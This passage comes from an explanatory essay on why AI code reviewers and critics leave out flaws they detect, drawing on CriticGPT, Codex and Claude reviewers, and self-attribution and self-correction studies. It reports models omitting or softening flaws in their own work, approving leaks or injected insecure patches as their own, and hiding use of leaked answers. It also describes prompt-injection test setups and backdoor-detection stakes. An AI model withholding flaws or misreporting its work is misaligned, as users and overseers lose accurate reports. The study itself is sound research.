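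The kinds of error that the critic dropped are better evidence of learned omission. The critic missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, and McAleese and colleagues roughly extrapolated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch up. This advantage did not fully carry over to natural errors, and they say that the critic "learns to omit many types of error" that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

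This is roughly what we would expect from the rewards. When a critique left out the inserted bug, the rater knew and could mark the critique down. But if contractors rarely inserted slow database queries, for example, a comment about one would seldom have matched the bug the rater had in mind, and might have looked like a nitpick. The critic would have lost little reward by leaving it out. The rewards would then have unintentionally set a low bar for reporting errors like the inserted ones and a high bar for reporting everything else.

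The contractors' own critiques may have added to this. They contained only the inserted bugs, so they were short, and contractors tended to rate them more generously than independent raters did. If the reward model was trained on those ratings, it could have learned to prefer critiques that name only one bug. McAleese and colleagues do not test this.

But "omit" may suggest more than the experiment found, because it did not separately test whether the critic still recognised the rarer errors. Training might have taught the critic not to mention slow queries it noticed, which would be withholding, or simply not to look for them. The finished critiques would be the same either way.

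### Forcing the critic to go on

To get more comprehensive critiques, McAleese and colleagues added a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs each time someone uses the critic. A CriticGPT critique consists of quoted pieces of the code, called highlights, each followed by a comment. Normally the model determines when the critique ends. During the search, software adds the marker that opens a new quotation, so the model has to quote another piece of code and comment on it.

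The procedure begins by sampling four critiques in this way. The reward model scores them and the search keeps the best two. It then removes the signal that ends each text, forces another highlight, and samples four continuations of each, making eight new critiques. Two more rounds add eight each, for a total of 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28. From these the search picks the critique with the highest value of

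reward score + bonus × number of highlights.

The size of the bonus determines how long a critique the search prefers. Suppose it has to choose between three critiques of the path function, with invented scores:

| Critique | Highlights | Reward score | Total with bonus 0.1 | Total with bonus 0.2 | Total with bonus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1.0 | **1.2** | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | **1.5** | 2.7 |
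| Long | 6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | **2.8** |

If only the medium and long critiques mention symbolic links, a reader gets that warning with a bonus of 0.2 but not 0.1. With a bonus of 0.5, the search picks the long critique, whose low reward score suggests that its extra comments are mostly nitpicks or false alarms.

Every comment earns the bonus, correct or not, so a bonus of *k* has roughly the same effect as lowering the bar to (*c* − *k*)/(*b* + *c*). In the first example, where the penalty for a false alarm was 3, a bonus of 0.4 would lower the bar from 75% to 65%, and the critic would report the bug it considered 70% likely to be real. This is only an approximation, because the real reward model scores whole critiques and does not add up separate comments.

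McAleese and colleagues tried four sizes of bonus. Larger bonuses produced more comprehensive critiques but also more spurious claims. The version they usually call CriticGPT uses the second-largest bonus and produces about four highlights on average, which was the median length among the critiques that the search sampled. The team could not say which setting was best for training other models, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole human rating process for each setting.

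The extra bugs that the search finds could come from better detection as well as fuller reporting. Forcing another highlight takes away the critic's option of stopping early, but the search also gives it 28 attempts instead of one and makes it comment on code it might otherwise have skipped. A bug that turns up on the third forced highlight may be one the critic had already detected and left out, or one it detected only because it had to write something about that line.

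The same search, with the same reward model, also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, although ChatGPT had not gone through the critic training. At least some of the gain therefore seems to come from searching harder rather than from undoing learned caution. How much each contributes is unknown, because McAleese and colleagues did not check separately whether the critic had detected the bugs that its shorter critiques left out.

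Human contractors also acted as a filter by editing critiques from CriticGPT before submitting their own. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's, with fewer nitpicks and invented problems. The contractors could see each comment before rejecting it, whereas a reader can't see comments that the critic itself has dropped.

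### Instructions that raise the bar

A developer can also raise the bar for reporting with one sentence in a prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that teams may at first see the model report fewer bugs than its predecessors, even though it is better at finding them. The likely cause is a review prompt written for an older model. If the prompt asks for high-severity issues only, or says "don't nitpick", Opus 4.8 might investigate the code just as thoroughly and identify the bugs, but not report the ones it judges not serious enough.

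In this case, the model withholds flaws because of its instructions. A team might have written "be conservative" for an older model that raised too many false alarms and only partly followed the instruction. A model that follows it fully will then report less than the team wanted. Anthropic says only that this "might" happen and publishes no figures with the warning, so the warning is a developer's account of its own model, not a measurement. Similar advice in its guide to Opus 5 suggests that the problem persisted beyond one release.

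The difficulty comes partly from words such as "important", which don't specify a bar. One reader might consider the flaw in the path function critical because it exposes private files, while another might call it minor because no directory named `/safedir-old` exists yet. For teams that want the model to do its own filtering, Anthropic recommends a concrete rule, such as reporting anything that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and omitting only style and naming issues.

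Instructions also affect what reviewers report. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues varied the guidelines for their reviewers from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, which shifted the trade-off between precision and recall. Since the model stayed the same, a lack of ability can't fully explain the shorter reviews. But asking for as many findings as possible may also make a model search more widely, so it might not have detected all the additional findings under the stricter guidelines.

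CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, has published figures that seem to support Anthropic's warning. Flores and Vijay (2026) ran Opus 4.8 on 100 open-source pull requests and compared it with the mix of models in CodeRabbit's product. Opus 4.8 produced 29 critical findings, compared with 35 for the mix, and 81 major findings, compared with 119. Their working explanation is that the model took conservative review prompts literally.

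Other figures in the same test fit this explanation less well. Minor findings and nitpicks both roughly doubled, though an instruction to report only severe problems should have reduced those first. Opus 4.8 may have given some bugs lower severity ratings, which would also shift findings from the top of the scale to the bottom. Flores and Vijay list dropping conservative language among the changes that made a measurable difference, but give no figures for that change alone.

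The severity labels affect which comments people read. When all comments are counted, Opus 4.8 raised what a senior reviewer would have flagged in 72% of the pull requests, compared with 68% for the product's mix. When only comments classed as actionable are counted, the figures were 61% and 62%. So in about 11% of the pull requests, Opus 4.8 raised the point only in a comment not classed as actionable, which a busy developer might never read.

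Instructions can also help a critic report more by giving it information it lacks. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes a change that renames an internal notification. The code still compiles, but another OpenAI service listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. A reviewer who doesn't know this has no reason to object. In OpenAI's tests, reviewers with written rules about such matters recovered 98% of the required findings, compared with 58.3% without them.

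Without the rule, the model probably did not recognise the renaming as a flaw, so the rule supplied missing knowledge and did not lower the bar for reporting. The 40-point difference is therefore not a withholding rate. Anyone who compares two prompts has to ask whether the better one supplied knowledge or lowered the bar.

### Reviewers tuned for precision

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge accepting somewhat lower recall. They argue that people stop using a slow or noisy reviewer, which then catches nothing. Suppose one critic reports 90% of the bugs but is so noisy that developers read only half of its comments, while another reports 60% of the bugs and developers read 90% of its comments. Developers would then learn about 45% of the bugs from the first critic and 54% from the second, even though the second withholds more.

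OpenAI put this preference into training as well as prompts. It trained a dedicated reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex, a 2025 model for programming, and aimed for a high ratio of useful comments to noise. Human evaluators compared the reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects with those of GPT-5, which was given a default prompt and shown only the changed lines. They found the reviewer's comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant. GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms.

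A new reviewer can catch more than the last one even with a higher bar for reporting. Access to the whole repository and the ability to run code helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and the later GPT-5.1-Codex improved both recall and precision again. Such gains can make it harder to notice that a reviewer with a high bar still leaves out some of the flaws it detects.

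Trębacz and colleagues want the opposite balance for checks during the training of code-writing models. They prefer to catch as many potential mistakes as possible, because the checker's output goes into an automatic score and false alarms don't waste anyone's time. They don't recommend using one checker for both jobs. A model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker might also start writing overly cautious code.

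Feedback from users can raise the bar further. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each comment from its Code Review product and uses the counts to tune the reviewer. Developers can give a false alarm a thumbs-down, but they can't rate a comment that the reviewer never posted. Unless some other signal makes up for this, the feedback penalizes false alarms but not omissions.

The same gap affects published success rates. When Anthropic launched the product, it reported that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but it did not report what share of real bugs the reviewer found. In the earlier example, a critic could reach 95% precision while withholding 42% of the flaws it detected.

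The amount of reasoning a reviewer does can also change what it reports. For its *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026), CodeRabbit tested the model on about 100 known issues from real pull requests, running each configuration three times. At the very high effort setting, 39.3% of the model's actionable comments hit a known issue, compared with 35.2% for the company's production mix, but the model caught fewer of the issues (55.2% against 61.1%). When CodeRabbit counted comments of every kind, the medium setting found the most issues but also produced more noise.

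Trębacz and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their reviewer more time to reason. Even with little time, it found a large share of the serious issues in their test set, and extra time mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. Perhaps a reviewer often finds a bug early and spends the rest of its time deciding whether the bug is real. That would help it discard false findings, but it would also give it more chances to reject correct ones.

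Neither test establishes this. The OpenAI test set contained only issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so new discoveries could not count in a model's favor. CodeRabbit measured comments after its own software had verified, merged and filtered them, so either the model or the software could have left out a missing bug. For Opus 4.8, Flores and Vijay found that less reasoning lowered both precision and the share of pull requests where the model raised the right point.

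### When a filter misleads

Users want much of this filtering. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* says that the reviewer posts only issues in its top two priority classes, P0 and P1. A developer who knows this can infer from a review with no comments that the reviewer found nothing it rated P0 or P1. The code may still have smaller bugs, and OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise.

Teams can also change the bar for reporting. OpenAI suggests that teams who want comments about typos in documentation instruct the reviewer to treat them as P1. This works, but a P1 label then shows only that someone wants to see a problem, not how serious it is. A team that runs the reviewer on its own servers has more control. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* explains how to reproduce the hosted review there with the prompt that comes with the tool.

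Anthropic's product reads a `REVIEW.md` file, in which a team can tell it to skip generated code, to require a citation from the source for every claim about behaviour, or to report problems in a certain folder only if they are "near-certain and severe". These requests are reasonable. For example, a team may not want a long discussion of a script it will run once and delete.

A high bar for reporting can mislead readers who didn't set it. Suppose a team lead writes the "near-certain and severe" rule for a folder of throwaway scripts, and a year later one of the scripts has become part of the payroll system. A new colleague changes it and gets a clean review. The reviewer followed its instructions, but the colleague doesn't realize that it may have left out flaws it considered less certain or less severe.

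Even a single user's setting can stay in effect after the reason for it has passed. Anthropic's review command for the terminal has effort levels, and at the lowest it reports only the findings it is most confident in. If the user doesn't specify a level, the command reuses the last one they typed, even from an earlier session. It displays a notice when this happens, so the user has a chance to realise that the review is narrower.

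The wording of an empty result can also mislead. When Anthropic's hosted reviewer finds no issues, it marks the pull request to show that it "detected" none, but its verification step may have discarded several candidates. If one of those was a real bug, part of the system did detect it, and the message is wrong in the sense of detection used here. "No findings passed verification" would be more accurate, though less reassuring.

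Leaving out minor issues misleads readers less if the review includes a count of them. One of Anthropic's suggested rules limits a review to five nitpicks and puts the number of any others in the summary. A reader who sees "12 more minor issues" knows that the reviewer held something back and can ask for it. Omitting the count would save one line of text, but the reader wouldn't know about the other 12. The count helps only if the reviewer judged severity correctly, however, since a security hole among the 12 would look like any other nitpick.

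Researchers face the same problem with benchmarks. If a test tells a critic to report only serious bugs but scores it on every known bug, a critic that follows the instruction will seem worse at detecting bugs than it is. Anthropic's warning about Opus 4.8 implies that an upgraded model could score lower than its predecessor for this reason. A fair test would either count only the bugs above the stated bar or ask the critic to report everything and leave the filtering to a later step.

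The bar is hardest to choose when a reviewer also serves as a safety check on other AI systems. Trębacz and colleagues see their reviewer as one of several defences against code with severe vulnerabilities, "whether accidentally or intentionally". Missing a deliberate backdoor could do far more harm than making an unnecessary comment. If catching one counts as 30 and a false alarm still counts as −3, the bar should be about 9%, far below what most developers would tolerate for ordinary bugs.

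In principle, one reviewer could apply both bars, reporting a possible backdoor at 10% confidence but a possible typo only when certain. But it would have to tell the two kinds of flaw apart, and someone who plants a backdoor has a reason to disguise it as a harmless mistake. A reviewer tuned to spare developers minor complaints might then detect the flaw, rate it as minor and leave it out.

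## Leniency toward a model's own work

The apparent author of a piece of work can also affect whether a critic objects to it. Developers often ask the model that wrote some code to review it too, sometimes in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same work either as their own or as a user's submission. Models often rated it higher when it appeared to be their own, a difference the team calls self-attribution bias.

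### One patch, three conversations

Suppose a model has written the path function from the earlier example and a developer wants it to rate the function's safety. The developer could ask in any of these ways:

- In a fresh-context review, the developer starts a new conversation and pastes the function into a message.
- In a previous-turn review, the function is already in the conversation as the model's last reply, and the developer's next message asks for a rating.
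- In a same-turn review, one request asks for both the function and the rating, and the model gives both in one reply.

Khullar and colleagues used the fresh-context rating as their baseline. The model and the code stay the same, so neither code quality nor a general lack of skill can explain a difference between the ratings.

They also varied whether the model had written the work it was rating. In an on-policy test, the model rates work it has just generated, while in an off-policy test it rates a fixed example from another model or a person. Researchers can still make a fixed example look like the model's own work by inserting it into the conversation as an earlier reply. The distinction matters because developers usually test reviewers on fixed examples, but an agent that checks itself in real use judges output it has just generated.

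The team tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For code correctness, the models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for bug reports in SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests, and then rated the patches. The team chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve and used the tests to determine which patches were correct.

For code risk, the team planted comments in the code, disguised as maintainers' notes, with instructions to add something insecure, such as a path flaw like the one in our example. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The team kept only patches in which the model followed the planted instruction, so every patch in this set contained a vulnerability.

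The computer-use tests included 200 fixed situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In another scenario, an assistant handling a company's email faced being replaced and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

### Which ratings went up

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that every passing patch is rated higher than every failing one.

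AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If a lenient reviewer added one point to every patch, more faulty patches would get through at a fixed pass mark, but the AUROC would not change. It falls only if the reviewer is more generous to faulty patches than to sound ones. An invented example with three patches of each kind shows the difference:

| Reviewer | Sound patches | Faulty patches | AUROC | Faulty patches rated 7 or more |
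|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 8, 8, 9 | 3, 4, 6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One point more for everything | 9, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 7 | 1.00 | 1 |
| More generous to faulty patches only | 8, 8, 9 | 5, 7, 9 | 0.72 | 2 |

The real results looked more like the last row. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in previous-turn review and 0.89 in same-turn review. GPT-5 ranked about one pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, but about 11 in 100 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings of correct patches also rose, but not by as much.

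A baseline of 0.99 suggests that the failing patches were easy to recognise. Subtler bugs would probably lower the fresh-context score too, and the experiment does not show how large the difference would then be.

In one of the code-risk settings, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a prompt injection. A developer can't tell from the ratio alone how many bad patches would get through, since rises from 2% to 10% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold. The planted comments could also have contributed to the increase if they were still visible during the self-review but not in the fresh context, because they might then have influenced the rating as well as the code.

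Some individual ratings changed far more. In the email scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a genuine document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Khullar and colleagues found that large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

### Fixed examples hide the effect

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. A developer who tested a reviewer only on another model's code would conclude that the format made no difference, and might set a pass mark too low for the reviewer's own code.

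This comparison changes both the judge and the origin of the code, so part of the difference could come from GPT-5 being more sensitive to the format than Sonnet 4. To check, the team had models rate each other's work in many combinations. The inflation was greatest when the author and the judge were the same model. If the previous-turn wording simply encouraged kinder ratings, it should have done so whichever model wrote the code.

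Fixed examples produced some bias in the computer-use situations, but the results for fixed essays were mixed. Khullar and colleagues say shifts in the model's own favour were more common, but their ranking of average shifts shows only three of the ten models shifting in that direction. The evidence that models are lenient toward code they have just written is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are lenient toward anything labelled as theirs.

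Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. The team showed each model insecure patches in a fresh context and said that it had written them, said that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Across these conditions, a model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The large shifts appeared when the model had generated the patch and the conversation itself implied this.

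The cause of this leniency is unclear. Khullar and colleagues compare the leniency to commitment bias in people, who may keep investing in a failing plan because they started it. They think models recognise their own answers in some way, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before rating code for harmfulness did not consistently change the bias. This test covered only one model and one task, so it doesn't rule out that other models could overcome the bias with more reasoning.

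### A changed judgement or a concealed one

The fresh-context ratings show that the model can tell the faulty patches from the sound ones, which is good evidence that it detected the flaws. But the ratings come from a different run, and the model may have judged the code differently the second time.

If the path function appears as the model's own earlier reply, for example, the model might assume that the `startswith()` test blocks outside files because it was meant to. In that case the model fails to detect the flaw in this run. Or the model might detect the flaw and still give a high rating, which would be withholding. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

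The leaked documents are a slightly different case. The model could see that it had sent them, so it is unlikely to have missed that. Its view of how much the leak mattered more probably changed. Similarly, a person who sends the wrong file and says "it was only one email" may sincerely believe the mistake was minor.

These ratings are also hard to treat as reviews because the results concern the scores, although the prompts for code correctness asked for a short explanation too. A reply could describe the `/safedir-old` problem and still rate the function 9 out of 10, so the study's numbers measure inflated ratings, not how often models leave out flaws they detect.

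Khullar and colleagues doubt that the bias has the same cause as a scheming model's deliberate protection of another copy of itself, though both can affect a safety check in similar ways. The models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming, so a model's approval of its own bad code is not, by itself, proof of scheming.

### An evaluator that argued away its findings

In an engineering post, an Anthropic developer describes a case where it is easier to see that the critic detected flaws. The developer was building web applications with several Claude agents. One wrote the code, and a separate evaluator clicked through the running program like a user, looked for bugs and decided whether the work passed.

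In early runs, the evaluator found legitimate problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tended to test superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. The developer read its logs to find where its judgement differed from their own, then rewrote its instructions. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this.

This is one developer's observation of their own system, with no count of how often the evaluator did this. But the logs show, as the ratings do not, that the evaluator identified the problems in the same run in which it approved the work. If its report left them out, the evaluator withheld them, but if the report mentioned them and still passed the work, the reader could disagree with the approval.

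The evaluator was also a separate agent, so self-review in the same conversation cannot explain its leniency. The developer thinks language models tend to be generous toward any language model's output, but found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the agent that wrote the code self-critical. When agents judged their own work, they tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre, especially in design, where no test could check their judgment.

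### Self-preference

A general preference for machine-written text is closer to self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output when choosing between alternatives. Khullar and colleagues review several studies of it. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this to self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler cause, that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that models also favour the output of related models.

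Self-preference can be harmless, since a strong model may choose its own answer over a weaker model's because the answer is better. To show bias, a researcher has to separate the model's preference for its own answer from the answer's quality. Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that self-preference caused errors disproportionately when the model's own answer was wrong.

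Tests of self-attribution bias avoid this problem because they keep the work the same and change only whether it appears in a user's message or in the model's own reply. Predictable phrasing alone can't explain the bias either, since the same patch is worded identically in both places. A critic could still be affected by both self-attribution and familiar phrasing. If it reviews a related model's code in a fresh context, it avoids self-attribution bias but may still favor the code because the phrasing is familiar.

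### The self-correction blind spot

Doubts about self-review predate both of these findings. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* cites several reports that models failed, at least under some conditions, to correct or even detect their own mistakes. It found that correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code. The reported failures did not show whether the models lacked the knowledge they needed or had it and did not use it.

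In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate the two by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then checking whether the model went on to reach the right answer. For example, a model typically objects when the user claims that 1 + 1 is 3, but it may end its reply without correcting the claim when the claim is already in that reply.

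He measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (success when the error is the model's) / (success when the error is the user's).

A model that recovers from 80% of a user's errors but only 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

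The models could clearly correct the errors, because adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Further training on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Both figures cover only wrong answers, but self-correction can also turn right answers into wrong ones, according to a study described in *Cross-Context Review* (2026).

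The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui inserted in the main test, so it doesn't measure the share of its own mistakes that a model could report but doesn't. When he took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them the same errors as a user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to detect the rest. A model often makes a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it, which limits how much a change of format can help.

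Nobody asked the models in this test for a review, either. They were continuing a reply or answering a message, and a model that rarely interrupts itself might still find the error if asked to look. The lack of a request may explain why Tsui found a large effect with errors that the models had not written, while Khullar and colleagues, who asked directly for ratings, found little bias on fixed examples of code. Tsui limits his claim to the error's position in the conversation because his design cannot separate position from authorship.

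### What developers measure in their own models

Developers now test for some of these behaviours before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had models grade records of another model's work, sometimes telling them that Claude had produced it and sometimes that a different AI had. Opus 4.7 scored the work up to 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale when told it was Claude's, while Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that a small bias of 0.1 points reappeared in Mythos 5.1.

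These numbers are reassuring about stated authorship, but Khullar and colleagues found that this cue has little effect. In the Opus 4.8 test, a smaller model, not the grader, had written all the graded work. A model could pass this test and still be lenient when asked to rate a patch it has just written.

Another test in the Opus 4.8 card is closer to real self-review. Anthropic gave the model a record of a coding session in which something had gone wrong, such as a failing test or a missing feature. It presented the session as the model's own and asked for a summary, sometimes cheerfully adding that the model seemed to have done a great job. Opus 4.8's summaries omitted the important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview.

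The improvement is large, but Anthropic acknowledges that it inserted the sessions into the conversation, so the model was summarising work it had not done. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that omissions could be more common when the failed work is the model's own. Anthropic's headline claim at launch does concern code the model has written. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet* reports the company's claim that Opus 4.8 was around four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in such code pass without comment.

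A model that leaves a problem out of its summary may not have noticed it. Anthropic argues that newer models increasingly do notice such problems but still fail to mention them, perhaps because they are focused on finishing the task. Its clearest evidence comes from a test in which a program handles bad data unreasonably, for example by counting a broken measurement as zero. In the most common failure, the model noticed the questionable logic but reported the resulting numbers anyway, and Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this. Opus 4.8 never reported a false number, and Claude Opus 5 also flagged the problem every time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

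A model can score perfectly on small planted flaws and still fail to disclose problems in its own work. The same card describes an early version of Opus 5 checking expenses. It noticed that two rules applied to one receipt, so adding both charges would count the receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both and note the overlap, but its final report included both without the note. Anthropic found this example among sessions that its monitoring had already flagged, so it is weak evidence of how often such omissions happen.

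Disclosure also seems to depend on what the model would have to admit. For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic gave models coding tasks in which a finished solution had been left in the files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user, and Opus 5 did so even more often, despite its perfect record with flawed data. Copying a correct solution is not a bug, so a model trained to finish tasks may not treat it as something to report. But the omission would mislead a user who wants to know whether the model can solve such problems.

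*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the card's graders come largely from the same family of models as the one under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If a Claude grader and a Claude author both treat an omission as unimportant, the score will not reflect it. Telling the grader that another company's model did the work would not fix this, because the grader and author would still share a standard for what is worth mentioning.

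## Testing withholding by asking about the same flaw in different ways

If a critic's review leaves out a flaw, a researcher can ask the critic a narrower question about the same work. Suppose a critic reviews the path function without mentioning the prefix bug, but answers "no" when asked directly whether the function is safe. The critic can apparently tell that something is wrong, so lack of ability may not explain the omission.

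### One function, four questions

The experiment needs pairs of programs that differ only in a seeded flaw, like the two copies of the path function described earlier. The critic reviews each version separately, as it would in ordinary use. The researcher then asks more direct questions in new conversations, since a critic that can see its earlier review may just repeat it.

| Request | What a correct answer requires |
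|---|---|
| "Review this function." | Finding the flaw and deciding that it is worth reporting |
| "Is this function flawed?" | Telling flawed work from sound work, for whatever reason |
| "Where is the flaw?" | Locating a flaw that the question says exists |
| "Is the `startswith()` test wrong?" | Checking one line that someone else has picked out |

The second question comes closest to measuring detection. The third helps to separate a vague suspicion from knowledge of a particular flaw, but it can also prompt the critic to invent a flaw in the sound version. The last question reveals the most about the flaw. A critic that skipped the line during its review may see the problem as soon as someone points to it, so a correct answer shows that the critic can verify the flaw but not that it found the flaw unaided. The critic may also take the question as a hint and say "yes" to anything, so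 the tester should ask the same question about the sound version.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, measured how much it helps to point a model to the relevant figure. They gave six models 31 full research papers in which a peer reviewer had documented a contradiction between a figure and the text. In one paper, a caption described a setup as handling text, but the diagram showed a photograph going into it. When the prompt only asked for a review, graders accepted 4.3% of the reviews as diagnosing the contradiction. When the prompt also named the figure, without indicating that anything was wrong with it, the rate rose to 20.4%. A general instruction to check for contradictions did not help.

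In most cases, the models probably never compared the right figure with the right sentence, although these rates, taken at face value, would mean that they withheld 79% of the contradictions they could detect. When the models first chose three figures to check, they included the flawed one in only 34% of runs, and the diagnosis rate was 4.8%. Mentioning a figure also doesn't show that a model has detected its flaw. In a larger set of open reviews, models mentioned the flawed figure 58% of the time and a neighbouring sound figure 54%.

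Even the 4.3% and 20.4% may be too high, because the graders were models. When two of the researchers audited a sample of the open reviews, they both confirmed only 10 of the 19 diagnoses the graders had accepted.

### From answers to a withholding rate

In an invented example, a critic reviews 100 programs with seeded flaws and reports the flaw in 55 of them. When the researcher asks whether each program is flawed, the critic answers "flawed" for 80 of them, but also for 20% of the sound versions. Comparing 80 with 55 gives a withholding rate of 25/80, or about 31%.

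Some of those 80 answers are probably lucky guesses, though. If the critic calls a fifth of sound programs flawed, it would presumably do the same with flawed programs in which it detected nothing. Let *h* be the share of flawed programs it calls flawed, *a* the share of sound ones it calls flawed, and *d* the share of flaws it really detects. Then

*h* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*a*, which gives *d* = (*h* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

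Here *d* is (0.80 − 0.20)/0.80, or 75%. The critic detected 75 flaws and guessed correctly on 5 of the other 25 programs. It reported 55, so it withheld 20 of the 75, or about 27%.

This estimate assumes that the critic detected every flaw it reported. If only 45 of the 55 reported flaws were among the 75 it detected, it left out 30 of them, and the withholding rate is 40%. As with the CD gap, the totals alone don't determine the rate, which could be anywhere from 27% to 60%.

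It also assumes that a "flawed" verdict refers to the seeded flaw. A critic might reject the path function because it prints error messages. The researcher can check this by asking for a reason and counting only the answers that name the seeded flaw. If 65 of the 80 do, the estimate falls to 10 withheld flaws out of 65, or 15%. But this stricter count misses any flaw that the critic detected but could not put into words, and the experiment is meant to find those too.

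The direct question may also make the critic look harder than it did during the review. When asked "is this function flawed?", the critic can focus on correctness, while in an open review it divides its attention between bugs, naming and missing tests. If so, the critic never detected some of the 20 flaws during the review, and the true rate is below 27%. With only 100 programs of each kind, chance alone could also move the estimate by ten points either way.

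### Whether the critic found the right flaw

Real critics often reject flawed work for the wrong reason. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, when GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation nearly always described the symptom but identified the type of bug in only 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

To check a critic's reasons, researchers need work in which experts have marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* provides this for medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Some of the errors are mistakes that models made on their own, and others were inserted deliberately by an expert or a model. Each model being tested had to say whether a solution was correct and identify any errors it found. Another model then compared that explanation with the expert's.

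| Material | Correct or flawed? Best F1 score | Names the expert's error: best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 | 80% |
| Hard science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Problems that apply theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 77% |
| Answers about surgery, judged sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 82% |

F1 combines precision and recall in a single score. Here it measures how well a model picks out the *correct* solutions, so subtracting the second column from the first doesn't give a withholding rate. The models also had instructions to name the errors, so these scores are weak evidence of what they would volunteer in an open review. The scores come from single runs of 2024 and 2025 models, and current models may well do better.

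On the science questions, however, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did but was worse at naming the error. The hardest material consisted of arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and the human baseline was 26%, so disagreement about what counts as the error may explain part of the difficulty.

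The same datasets show how much a researcher can help a critic find a flaw without pointing to a line. When o3 saw the correct science solution beside the flawed one, its description of the first error agreed with the expert's 79% of the time. The best score without the correct solution was 69%. Comparing two solutions is easier than reviewing one, so the difference is not evidence of withholding.

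The choice of seeded flaws also affects the result. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models reviewing answer keys with planted defects caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check whatever is on the page, but to notice a gap it has to think of what should be there. A withholding rate measured only on inserted errors may not apply to omissions, such as a missing permission check.

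*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) likewise found that missing steps were the hardest kind of error for models to detect in a chain of reasoning. Models caught more of them when asked specifically about omissions, but they also objected more often to sound reasoning.

### Better detection or a lower bar

The correction for guessing treats detection as all or nothing, but a critic may be 60% sure of one flaw and 95% sure of another. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of human perception, allows for this. It assumes that each program gives the critic some amount of evidence of a flaw, and that the critic objects when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

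*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

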